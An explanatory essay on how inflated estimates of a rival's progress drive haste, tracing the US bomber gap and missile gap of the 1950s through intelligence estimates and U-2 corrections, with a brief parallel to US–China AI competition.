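# Overestimates of rival progress as a driver of haste, from the missile gap to AI

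## How a belief about a rival's progress leads to haste

States and companies that compete over a weapon or a technology have to judge how far along their rivals are, usually without being able to look. Judging too high can give them a reason to hurry. The standard example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States, by the early 1960s. Their December 1957 estimate was up to 500 by the middle of 1961, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff. In September 1961, when the agencies sharply cut their estimates, the Soviet Union had about four on launchers. In the State Department's edition of *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), the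 agencies themselves put the whole deployment of the first Soviet ICBM at four launchers on one site.

Since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed many Americans, people have made a similar argument about artificial intelligence. In each case it helps to ask what people believed about the rival, what was true, what they hurried because of the belief, and whether they gave up safety they could have kept. Historians can usually answer the first two questions, but there is much less evidence on the other two, for both the missile gap and AI.

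### The chain from estimate to lost safety

An overestimate is a judgement of a rival's capability or pace that later evidence shows to have been too high. It harms safety only through a chain of four links:

1. Somebody estimates the rival's capability or pace too high.
2. The people who control a programme believe the estimate.
3. They speed the programme up because of it.
4. The speed eats into the safety margin, meaning the testing, review, safeguards and spare time that stand between a programme and an accident.

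Each link can fail. The estimate may be right or too low, or it may be too high and make no difference. Garthoff lists several substantial overestimates from the 1950s, including the growth of the Soviet submarine fleet, a Soviet aircraft carrier force and the number of all-weather fighters. Every agency accepted these estimates, but they had no important influence on national policy.

The third link is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In *War and Misperception*, Robert Jervis (1988) considers the same problem for the errors that preceded the First World War. He suspects that Germany would have gone to war in 1914 even if its leaders had known that they would face Britain, France and Russia together, so that misjudgement probably changed little. But Europe's leaders might well have held back if they had foreseen four years of slaughter. Jervis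 cautions that such hypothetical questions have no conclusive answers. It is similarly hard to tell whether a weapons programme sped up because of an alarming estimate, since it may also have had a patron in Congress, a new technology to exploit or a budget to spend.

As for the fourth link, a government can move faster without reducing safety. It can spend more to build a second factory or develop two designs at the same time, while keeping the testing unchanged.

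A loss of safety is *needless* if the same or a better outcome was available at a slower pace, given the true state of the rival. An overestimate alone does not make the loss needless, because a rival with half the expected missiles may still be close enough that slowing down would have made the outcome worse. A loss can also be needless even though people at the time may have had no way of knowing the rival's true state. Jervis likewise asks whether to judge a perception by whether it proved correct or by how reasonable it was on the information available. His example is Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, who read Hitler correctly soon after 1933. Jervis is not sure that Vansittart had better reasons or more evidence than the colleagues who read Hitler wrongly.

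Hurrying can be sensible even when planners know it will probably prove needless. The argument goes back to Jervis, who pointed out in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that leaders have to weigh how harmful each possible error would be as well as how likely it is. He was writing about judgments of a rival's hostility, but the same reasoning applies to judgments of its capability. Let *p* be the chance that the rival really is ahead, *M* the harm from being caught unprepared, and *N* the harm from an unneeded rush. Hurrying is the better choice whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*N*. If *p* is 0.1 and *M* is twenty times *N*, the two sides are 2*N* and 0.9*N*, so the planner should hurry even though the rush will prove unnecessary nine times out of ten.

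Much then depends on what *N* includes. Garthoff recalls that the estimators of the 1950s thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, similarly argued for building up arms when Soviet intentions were in doubt, because if the Russians turned out not to be aggressive, the only consequence would be wasted money. Jervis cites the remark as an example of leaders failing to see how threatening their own measures look to the other side. Counting only money also leaves out accidents and the rival's response. Garthoff faults the estimators for treating Soviet forces as fixed, when Soviet leaders were partly reacting to what the United States built. A crash programme to counter an imagined force could therefore help prompt the rival to build one.

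### Capability and intent

The American figures came from National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). An NIE is the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies, with dissents recorded in footnotes, and the agreement can be loose. The August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (State Department edition), set out three illustrative Soviet programmes because the agencies could not settle on one. The Director of Central Intelligence favoured the programme with 400 ICBM launchers in mid-1963, the Air Force favoured the one with 700, and the Army and Navy favoured the one with 200.

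A capability estimate is a judgement of what a rival can do, while an intent estimate is a judgement of what it is trying to do. The two are easy to confuse. In the State Department's edition of *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, the agencies judged that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to have 500 ICBMs operational in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest. They warned in a footnote that they had picked the number arbitrarily to measure capacity, and that it was not an estimate of how many the Soviets would probably want or stockpile. A reader who skipped the footnote could mistake the figure for a forecast of the Soviet arsenal.

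To forecast a rival's progress, an estimator has to assume something about the rival's effort. In *SNIE 11-10-57* (1957), a special estimate written two months after the Soviet satellite Sputnik, US intelligence agencies judged that Soviet ICBM development had an extremely high priority and might already be on a "crash" basis. They expected Moscow to seek a substantial force as rapidly as possible, but Soviet leaders chose to wait for a better missile. Satellite photographs can correct a count of launchers more readily than an assumption about intent. In the State Department's edition of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961), the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers but still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred as soon as practicable.

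The reasoning can also become circular if analysts infer a rival's weapons from its ambitions and policymakers then infer its ambitions from those weapons. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo describes a school of thought which holds that states should judge an adversary's intentions partly by its military capabilities, and above all by significant changes in its arms. American estimators often reasoned in the other direction, from intentions to weapons. In an NIE of March 1956, reprinted in the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, they explained that current evidence was too incomplete to support a forecast three years ahead, so they had also relied on judgements of how Soviet leaders "may assess their future requirements".

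In AI, estimates of a rival's progress concern its models. A model is a program that a developer trains on large amounts of data until it can write, reason or produce computer code. A *frontier model* is among the most capable in existence at a given date. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Outsiders can test an open-weight model directly, which no American could do with a Soviet missile in 1958, so the evidence on the capability of released models is far better than the evidence available in the Cold War. A company's unreleased models and its plans stay hidden, so estimators are still largely guessing about its intent.

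### Mistake, exaggeration, caution and pretext

An alarming estimate may be an honest mistake. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the agency's ICBM estimates of the period as "reasonable, although erroneous". The CIA is not a neutral judge of its own estimates, but Garthoff largely agrees. Apart from the Air Force's position, he attributes the errors to real uncertainty about Soviet tests, production and effort, not to poor analysis of the available information.

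The literature on deliberate exaggeration uses the term *threat inflation* in more than one sense. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than disinterested analysis would justify, and add that many scholars find the definition imperfect. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* defines it more broadly as any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, with or without lying. The broader sense is more useful for comparing cases. In that sense, threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, whether by honest error or by design. Because the standard is the evidence available at the time, a careful analyst with poor information can overestimate a threat without inflating it.

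Because motives are hard to observe, Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers four signs that separate inflation from ordinary caution:

- claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case assertions on a whole range of questions that have little to do with one another
- a double standard that favours the more alarming intelligence
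- circular argument, with hostile intentions as proof of weapons and the weapons as proof of the intentions

Kaufmann finds all four in the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq in 2002 and 2003. In his account, top officials had already chosen the policy and picked intelligence for its political usefulness, and the information to refute nearly all their claims existed before the war. For the missile estimates, decisive evidence came later, with photographs taken in 1961. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly distinguishes deliberate inflation of a threat from genuine emphasis on it in the current American debate about China.

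Planners can prepare for the worst case without believing anything false. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, in the State Department's text, the Army's intelligence chief judged that at the start of that year the Soviets could have launched only a few ICBMs in an emergency, probably from test facilities. He added that for planning purposes it was prudent to assume that they already had a first operational force. Such an assumption becomes misleading when people repeat it without saying that it was made for planning. The Cato Institute chapter identifies this as a common abuse, in which a speaker highlights a dangerous possibility and omits its probability.

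Finally, someone may use an estimate, even a correct one, to justify a programme they already wanted. The Cato Institute chapter treats this as the normal case, in which estimates of danger serve policy preferences more than they cause them. That is probably too sweeping, but the early Cold War offers some support. According to Garthoff, NSC 68, the American strategy paper of April 1950, took from the CIA a somewhat inflated forecast of 200 Soviet atomic bombs by mid-1954, but ignored the CIA's view that such a stockpile would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. Where an estimate is only a pretext, the third link of the chain is missing, and a better estimate would not have slowed the programme. One way to check for this is to see whether demand for the programme came before the estimate and continued after it was corrected.

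### Why estimates run high

Jervis concludes that states are more likely to overestimate others' hostility than to underestimate it. That claim is about intent, and the record on capability is more mixed. American estimates of Soviet forces in the 1950s were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, though several pressures push such estimates upwards.

The most basic cause of overestimates is scarce evidence. Realist scholars, as Thrall and Cramer summarise them, hold that poor intelligence and unreadable intentions regularly produce overestimates, so much of what later looks like exaggeration was an attempt to cope with uncertainty. Analysts fill the gaps with assumptions about the rival's plans, and these assumptions tend to overrate the rival. Jervis hypothesised in a 1968 article that actors see others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. An analyst who imagines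 a rival carrying out a single plan will make too little allowance for technical failures and changes of mind.

Unequal penalties for error also encourage overestimates. Jervis notes that some parts of a bureaucracy feel it is their duty to be suspicious, and that decision makers often think they are "playing it safe" when they assume hostility in doubtful cases. Analysts are probably blamed more for missing a real threat than for overrating one, since they can expect an inquiry after a miss but can defend an overestimate as prudence. This difference in blame is an inference, and it is harder to document than the unequal consequences of the two errors.

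The people who estimate a rival's progress often have a stake in the result. Jervis observed that the CIA had developed a view of the Cold War that made its own espionage and covert work look indispensable, which he could explain without assuming bad faith. The Cato Institute chapter adds that few organisations outside government can afford to monitor foreign missiles, so the public hears about threats mainly from organisations that are paid to counter them. During the missile gap, the Air Force consistently gave the highest estimates and the Army and Navy the lowest. This pattern is consistent with self-interest but does not prove it, because the services also interpreted the evidence differently.

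Feeling powerful may also make people perceive more threat. In the survey experiments of *The Damocles Delusion*, feeling powerful made American respondents think more intuitively, with more loss aversion and a greater sense of urgency, and this raised the threat they perceived. Similarly, in a reanalysis of a 2020 survey of Russian elites, those who felt that Russian power was rising were more likely to see the United States, Ukraine and NATO as threatening. If the effect holds for people who make real decisions, leaders of a country that is ahead could still overestimate the threat from a rival.

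The rival may also be bluffing. At a Moscow air display in 1955, according to the CIA history, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten heavy bombers past the stand in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least twenty. In the September 1961 estimate, as given in the State Department's text, American intelligence agencies wrote that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". A weaker power has a motive to look strong, and analysts who already expect it to be strong have little reason to doubt what they see.

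## The bomber gap, 1954 to 1957

The Moscow air display of July 1955 is the best-known episode of the "bomber gap", the American belief that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range jet bombers. But Air Force intelligence had already formed this belief in April, based on rehearsals for a parade later cancelled because of rain, and the Air Force had announced faster bomber production before the July display.

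### From ten aircraft to seven hundred

The alarm centred on the M-4, a four-engine Soviet jet bomber that NATO called the Bison. American analysts compared it with the new B-52. Both were heavy bombers, meant to attack another continent and return. Medium bombers, such as the Soviet Badger, could reach North America only on one-way missions.

Western observers first saw the Bison over Moscow in April 1954, and a false alarm followed within days. According to the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1954), American officials reported nine "probable" Bisons at a rehearsal for the May Day parade. Air Force intelligence inferred that series production had begun by about July 1953, although it had not expected this before 1956. The CIA's *May Day Parade* (1954) records that only one Bison appeared on May Day itself, alongside nine of the new medium bombers, and that the agency's estimators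 saw no reason to change their forecasts. In June, the CIA's *Soviet Type 37 and Type 39 Jet Bombers* (1954) suggested that the Bison was still a prototype. The observers in April had probably mistaken medium bombers for heavy ones.

The rehearsals of April 1955 had a much larger effect. Observers now saw as many as ten Bisons flying together. *May Day* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council, sets out the Air Force analysts' reasoning. They inferred from ten bombers in the air that at least 17 existed, presumably because some of any fleet is always out of service. They concluded that series production must have started in August 1954, about a year earlier than expected. They then projected 55 Bisons by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957, with output reaching 13 a month. The previous estimate was 50 in service by the middle of 1957.

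Most of the 247 came from assuming that production would speed up. Seventeen aircraft in nine months is about two a month, but the projection required nearly five a month for the rest of 1955 and eight a month over the following two years. According to David's *Communist Parades as an Intelligence Target* (2018), the Air Force had combined the sightings with estimates of Soviet production capacity. Analysts could judge a factory's capacity from its floor space, and the growth of its output from a learning curve, which describes how labour per aircraft falls as a workforce gains experience. On an 80 per cent curve, for example, each doubling of the number built cuts the labour per aircraft by a fifth, so the sixteenth aircraft takes about 41 per cent of the labour of the first. Both methods estimate what a factory could produce if its government wanted as many bombers as possible, and the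 Soviet government turned out to want far fewer.

The CIA did not dispute these figures at first. According to its *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955), officials told the council on 5 May that photographs had raised the count to at least 13 Bisons, and that the Soviet programme was running "a good bit ahead of ours", meaning the B-52 programme. The United States still had more aircraft. *New Russian Planes* (1955), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, relayed an American magazine's count of about 30 B-52s and at least ten Bisons.

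The forecast peaked in the CIA's March 1956 NIE, *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956). The agencies estimated that Soviet units had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears (turboprop heavy bombers), and expected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. They argued mainly from intent, reasoning that Soviet leaders would consider it essential to be able to strike American nuclear forces, would have to rely on aircraft to do so, and would therefore build many long-range bombers. The agencies also warned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, which is what happened.

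The later forecasts come from *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, in which the president's son compared the 1957 and 1958 estimates for the White House staff. His figures include tankers as well as bombers.

| Estimate | Forecast of Soviet heavy bombers |
|---|---|
| 1954 | About 100 jet bombers by mid-1959 |
| Air Force, April 1955 | 247 Bisons by the end of 1957 |
| March 1956 | 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959 |
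| November 1957 | 250–450 in 1959, 400–600 in 1960 |
| 1958 | 100–150 in 1959, 100–200 in 1960 |

According to the CIA's history of the estimates, the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service throughout the Cold War. In briefing notes, however, the CIA (1965) estimated that they had built 150 Bisons by 1961. Even with the higher figure, the two types together total little more than a third of the 700 bombers forecast for mid-1959. The 1954 forecast, which the agencies abandoned after the sightings, was much closer.

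### The air show of July 1955

Historians disagree about what the Soviets did at the July display. The CIA history repeats the historian Lawrence Freedman's account that ten Bisons passed for 20, and adds that analysts could infer a fleet of up to 40 from such a sighting. Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) that the same ten Bears and Bisons flew past six times, so Americans thought they had seen 60 bombers.

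The record closest to the event supports neither version. The day after the show, the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1955) listed 12 Bisons and seven Bears. It added that there were no more of the new aircraft than observers had seen in practice flights, and it did not mention a repeated pass. Other observers may have counted differently, so the story could still be true. But the CIA history is unreliable on details of these displays. It describes many Bisons at a 1955 May Day air display that never took place, and only three Bears at the July show.

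The trick matters less than its fame suggests, because the Air Force had already projected 247 Bisons in April. The CIA history suggests that the ten Bisons over Moscow were probably all that had been built at the time. If so, the Soviets may have misled the Americans simply by showing every Bison they had, and the Air Force's first mistake was to treat the ten as a sample of a larger fleet. The Soviets certainly wanted attention. According to the CIA's *Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans* (1955), Soviet engineers at a trade fair in Toronto promised that the coming display would make American air power look obsolete. Two years later, the CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) still counted only ten Bisons in the May Day display, along with nine Bears.

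### The Senate hearings

Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions, had been the first Secretary of the Air Force. In April 1956 he opened hearings on American air power that eventually heard about 100 witnesses. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger than the United States from 1958 and might therefore feel it should attack. The Air Force Chief of Staff testified that he had asked for six more wings of long-range jet bombers, or about 300 B-52s.

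The subcommittee accepted the Air Force's case. It concluded that the Soviet Union already had more jet heavy bombers than the United States and was building them faster (*The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1957). It blamed the government for tending to "ignore or underestimate" Soviet progress. As evidence it cited the May Day air show of 1955, at which the Soviets had supposedly flown more such bombers in one formation than the United States had produced. But rain had cancelled that show, and the 10 to 13 Bisons seen in rehearsal were far fewer than the roughly 30 B-52s reported in the press.

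The hearings turned an intelligence estimate into a budget dispute. In June 1956, according to *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*, Senate Democrats planned to add $1.16 billion for the Air Force to President Eisenhower's defence budget of $34.9 billion. Republicans offered a compromise increase of $500 million. The Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, called the effort "phony" and described the Bison as vastly inferior to the B-52.

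### What the U-2 photographs settled

The correction began while the hearings were still under way. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, U-2 reconnaissance aircraft made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. The Air Force claimed at the time that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, interpreters found none at any of the nine long-range bomber bases the July flights photographed.

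This was strong evidence against a large operational fleet, since such a fleet would have been hard to keep away from all nine bases. But it did not establish how many Bisons existed, because some might have been at other bases, at the factory or at a test centre. David notes that the U-2 photographed only 15 per cent of the country in all its successful flights up to 1960. The photographs also could not show how many bombers Moscow planned to build.

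The agencies therefore corrected their estimates of the current bomber force sooner than their forecasts. The CIA began issuing new Bison production figures in November 1956. A year later, in the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), the agencies still expected a large force, though they no longer agreed on its size. John Eisenhower recorded that the Air Force held that the forecast of 400 to 600 aircraft covered bombers alone, without tankers, while the Army and the Joint Staff thought the figures too high and the Navy favoured the lower limit. The agencies did not conclude until the 1958 estimate that Moscow had probably decided against a rapid build-up. David says the U-2 flights of 1956 and 1957 conclusively ended the controversy, which seems right for the number of bombers in service but not for the forecasts.

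Secrecy slowed the correction further. Officials could not tell Congress about the U-2, so members could not see why the figures had changed. Some suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old estimates to win money, and others suspected that the White House had ordered lower ones to save money. Even inside the CIA, only people in certain posts could see the photographs, and the agency kept the information out of its own publications, so many analysts who could have used it never saw it. In February 1957, seven months after the flights, the Air Force's supporters could still print the subcommittee's finding that the Soviet Union led in heavy bombers.

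### What the alarm added to American production

The dates rule out most of the popular claim that the bomber gap caused the United States to build more than 2,000 B-47s and almost 750 B-52s.

The Air Force deployed the B-47, a medium bomber, in 1953, before the Bison first appeared. By May 1955, according to figures in the Press, the United States had about 1,500 B-47s, roughly three quarters of the eventual total. No gap existed in this class either. The Symington subcommittee itself found that the United States had several times as many medium jet bombers as the Soviet Union.

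The B-52 also predates the alarm. Time reported that the Air Force under Secretary Thomas Finletter, who left office in January 1953, told Boeing to tool up for full-scale production before the first test aircraft had left its hangar. As early as 1948, a presidential commission chaired by Finletter called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable.

The alarm led the United States to build bombers faster. Around the start of June 1955, after weeks of argument about the relative strength of the American and Soviet air forces, the Air Force announced that it would speed up B-52 production by 35 per cent. According to Time, the United States would reach its existing goal of 500 B-52s in 1958 instead of 1959. The July air show cannot have caused this change, because it took place a month after the announcement. Time reported that the spring flights also led the Air Force to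 reconsider its jet fighters and issue a new production schedule, though the F-100 stayed at its existing rate.

A second increase followed in 1956, when Wilson raised the production goal from 17 B-52s a month to 20. The Senate hearings were probably not the cause, since he raised it shortly before the Air Force gave its alarming testimony there, according to Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*. Boeing was then building about six a month and, as the Press (1956) reported, was not due to reach 20 until early 1958. Wilson cut the goal to 15 in 1957, so the second increase was mostly never carried out. He explained that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production. He also wanted to avoid filling the force with older models while Boeing tested an improved one.

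The 1955 plan called for 500 B-52s, and the Air Force eventually received nearly 750. The alarm could have added at most about 250 aircraft, and it probably added far fewer, because production continued for years after the agencies had lowered their estimates. The correction also held production down. According to the CIA account, the U-2 photographs allowed the White House to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s to "catch up" with the Soviets.

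There is very little evidence on whether the acceleration made anyone less safe. The clearest gamble in the B-52 programme was preparing for full production before testing. Finletter, who defended this as "a sound and calculated risk", made the decision years before the alarm. The Symington subcommittee reported that a shortage of skilled staff was leading to poor maintenance and "unnecessary deaths" in the forces. Three hundred more bombers would have required more of these scarce mechanics, so the White House may have avoided some accidents by refusing the Air Force's requests.

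## The missile gap: how the estimates were made and corrected

As American analysts gave up their forecasts of a huge Soviet bomber fleet, they began to forecast a huge missile force. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced that an intercontinental rocket had flown. The claim was plausible because, according to an estimate in the National Security Archive, the Soviets had been building a test range since mid-1955 that ran about 3,500 nautical miles from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan to Klyuchi on the Kamchatka Peninsula. On 4 October a rocket of the same type carried Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, call the launch a "psychological shock" to the American public.

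The United States was developing the Atlas ICBM but planned to have only 24 ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961, far fewer than American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have. The Atlas figures come from a chapter on the missile gap by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints it with a once-secret history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter.

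During the bomber gap, Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. Kaplan argues that when the bombers failed to appear, it applied the same number to missiles. This is hard to prove, but it fits the agencies' admission in 1958 that they had picked the figure of 500 missiles arbitrarily.

### Six estimates in four years

The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* gave the most alarming forecast in the series on 10 December 1957. The agencies expected trained Soviet units to have up to ten prototype ICBMs sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviet Union could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* placed the 500-missile mark between mid-1960 and mid-1962, and explained that impressive Soviet tests had led the agencies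 to re-evaluate the programme. The only dissent came from the Army and concerned the missile's range.

By August 1958 the agencies had pushed these dates back somewhat. They conceded in the State Department's text that they had "no direct evidence" of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs.

Both estimates described what the Soviet Union could do, but in February 1960, in the US Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the agencies for the first time forecast how many missiles it would probably have ready on launchers. They could not agree on the number, and Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August estimate. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the mid-1961 figures for the August estimate's three rival programmes. The agencies lowered their forecast in June 1961, in the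 CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and cut it sharply in September.

| Estimate | Main forecast | Air Force | Army and Navy | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | No dissent | Army dissent on range only | No dissent |
| August 1958 | 500 missiles in 1961, or 1962 at the latest | No dissent | No dissent | No dissent |
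| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 | 185, rising to 640 in mid-1963 | About 140 | Towards 200 |
| August 1960 | 150 launchers in mid-1961, 400 in mid-1963 | 200, then 700 | 50, then 200 | Between the main forecast and the Air Force's |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 | At least 120 | No more than a few | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time | About 50 | No dissent | No dissent |
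| *Later count* | *4 launchers in mid-1961* | | | |

The forecasts of early 1960 were therefore 35 to 50 times too high for a date less than 18 months away. Even the Army and Navy's August 1960 estimate of 50 launchers was more than ten times too high. By June 1961 the two services were right about the current force, but their forecasts for the next two years were still too high. Parkinson and Potter give the actual totals as 38 launchers in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963.

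The agencies several times pushed back the date by which they expected the Soviet Union to have a large missile force, but they kept predicting one. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who had worked on the estimates, wrote in a 1968 paper that after December 1957 the estimators meant to make "relatively gradual adjustments" (the paper is filed in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, 1970). Gradual adjustment is sensible if the starting figure rests on evidence, but here it kept an arbitrary number in circulation for more than two years.

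### Working out what a rational planner would build

American analysts knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests. They tracked flights by radar and intercepted the missiles' radio signals, and U-2 aircraft photographed the launch site. In an unpublished draft of a briefing note from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the estimates, was confident that the agencies had detected virtually all successful ICBM launches. He thought the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that "we would prefer to pass over it completely". He explained that the agencies gave numbers anyway because the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer.

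The estimators filled the gap by putting themselves in the place of a Soviet planner. In the February 1960 estimate the US Intelligence Board called its judgement of Soviet force goals the "critical feature", and reached it roughly as follows:

1. Soviet planners would want to destroy American bombers and missiles before they could retaliate.
2. Given the estimated accuracy and reliability of the Soviet missile, that would take 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961.
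3. Such a force would require a crash programme, of which there was no sign, and some American weapons would survive anyway.
4. Soviet leaders would therefore settle for a smaller force, large enough to deter an attack or to strike first if they believed one was coming.

The Air Force rejected the last two steps. Its intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority and that cost would not stop them. The agencies therefore disagreed mainly about the aims of leaders they could not observe.

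The calculation in the second step is also very sensitive to its inputs. If one missile has a chance *p* of destroying its target, *n* missiles have a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.5, four missiles per target give a 94 per cent chance. With *p* at 0.3, the same chance takes eight. A hundred targets would then require either 400 missiles or 800, depending on *p*, which nobody in Washington could measure. By August 1960 the agencies had concluded that such results were "too various" to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals, according to the State Department's text of that month's estimate.

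The production figures were no more certain. Parkinson and Potter report that the low end of the February 1960 range matched the output of one factory and the high end the output of two, though nobody had found either factory. In an annex to the June 1961 estimate, the CIA and the other agencies judged that a single large plant could build 10 to 15 ICBMs a month at its peak, and 200 to 300 in total by mid-1961, but they had still not identified the plant.

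The Soviet decision to wait for a better missile probably dates from about 1958. The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was a good space rocket but an awkward weapon. According to the annex, it was about twice as bulky as the Atlas. Each missile needed enough propellant to fill at least five large rail tank cars, and crews could not store the propellant in the missile for long. The analysts knew all this by 1961, but they used it mainly to work out where launch sites would be. They gave too little weight to the possibility that a sensible planner would not want many such missiles.

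In 1958 the U.S. intelligence agencies underestimated the size of the Soviet missile because they assumed that Soviet planners would act rationally. They had some evidence that it carried a payload of 5,000 pounds, but judged 2,000 pounds more likely, partly because a heavier missile would be so hard to move and operate. The actual warhead weighed about 6,000 pounds.

The expectation of a large missile force had some basis, however. In September 1961 the agencies found good evidence for their existing estimate of 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The Soviets had built many missiles, but few that could reach the United States.

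### Why missing launch sites counted as undiscovered ones

By 1959 the agencies had reason to doubt their forecasts. A panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959. Parkinson and Potter report that the Soviets had carried out only 15 when the panel met again in late August. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, but still allowed for as many as 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

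The search for launch sites was even less productive. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. It classed four others as possible and none as probable. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but nobody had seen anything on that scale.

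The estimators had some reason to discount this, because the Soviets were extremely secretive about missiles. According to the CIA annex, they moved missile equipment at night, rerouted Western observers and used masking addresses to hide where missile troops were stationed.

An unsuccessful search should count for more when it covers more ground. Suppose that the Soviet Union had ten launch complexes scattered at random, and that photographs covered 15 per cent of the country, about as much as the U-2 had photographed by 1960. The chance of missing all ten would be 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent. An empty search would therefore be about five times as likely if no complexes existed as if ten did, which is evidence but not proof. With 50 per cent coverage, the chance of missing all ten would fall to about one in a thousand. Real sites were not scattered at random, since they had to be near railways,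 but the example suggests that the failed searches deserved some weight even in 1960.

The Army's intelligence chief argued much the same in an August 1960 footnote to the State Department's text. He objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the Army and Navy figures seriously, partly because both services competed with the Air Force for money. The Air Force had an equally obvious interest in a high figure.

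According to Kaplan, intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which operated the American bombers, gave briefings meant to prove that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. By that reasoning, photographs that showed no missiles could never be evidence that there were none.

### Khrushchev's boasts and the 1960 campaign

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimates. In February 1959 he announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". The CIA asked for an analysis of such claims, but Parkinson and Potter found that two of its papers that year accepted mass production as a fact. A year later the agencies still could not establish a production rate or identify an operational launch site. According to the State Department's text of a 1960 estimate, they believed in series production because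 of the progress of the tests, which lent credibility to Khrushchev's claims. But the tests were equally consistent with a missile that the Soviets never meant to build in large numbers.

Senator Stuart Symington, who had led the 1956 hearings on air power, took up the missile gap in the summer of 1958. His informant was Thomas Lanphier, a former aide then at Convair, which made the Atlas missile. In Kaplan's account, Lanphier told Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, that CIA staff were hiding the true number of Soviet ICBM tests. Dulles ordered a check, which confirmed the CIA's count of six. Lanphier's sources had probably counted tests of shorter-range missiles as well.

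Lanphier had nevertheless noticed a real contradiction between the six tests and the forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. He inferred that some tests had been missed, but over the following months Dulles and his staff came to accept that the forecast was too high.

Symington took his complaint to President Eisenhower on 29 August. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything that senior intelligence officials knew. He was thinking of the U-2 and of a radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests, neither of which he would reveal to Congress. He also had private doubts because his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, had looked into the bomber gap at his request and reported that it had rested on false assumptions about production.

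Secrecy was part of Eisenhower's difficulty, but publishing all his intelligence would not have settled the matter. The U-2 photographs covered the test ranges but left most of the possible deployment areas unseen, so he could have shown only that no one had found a Soviet ICBM base, not that none existed. To spare relations with Moscow, he had also stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy.

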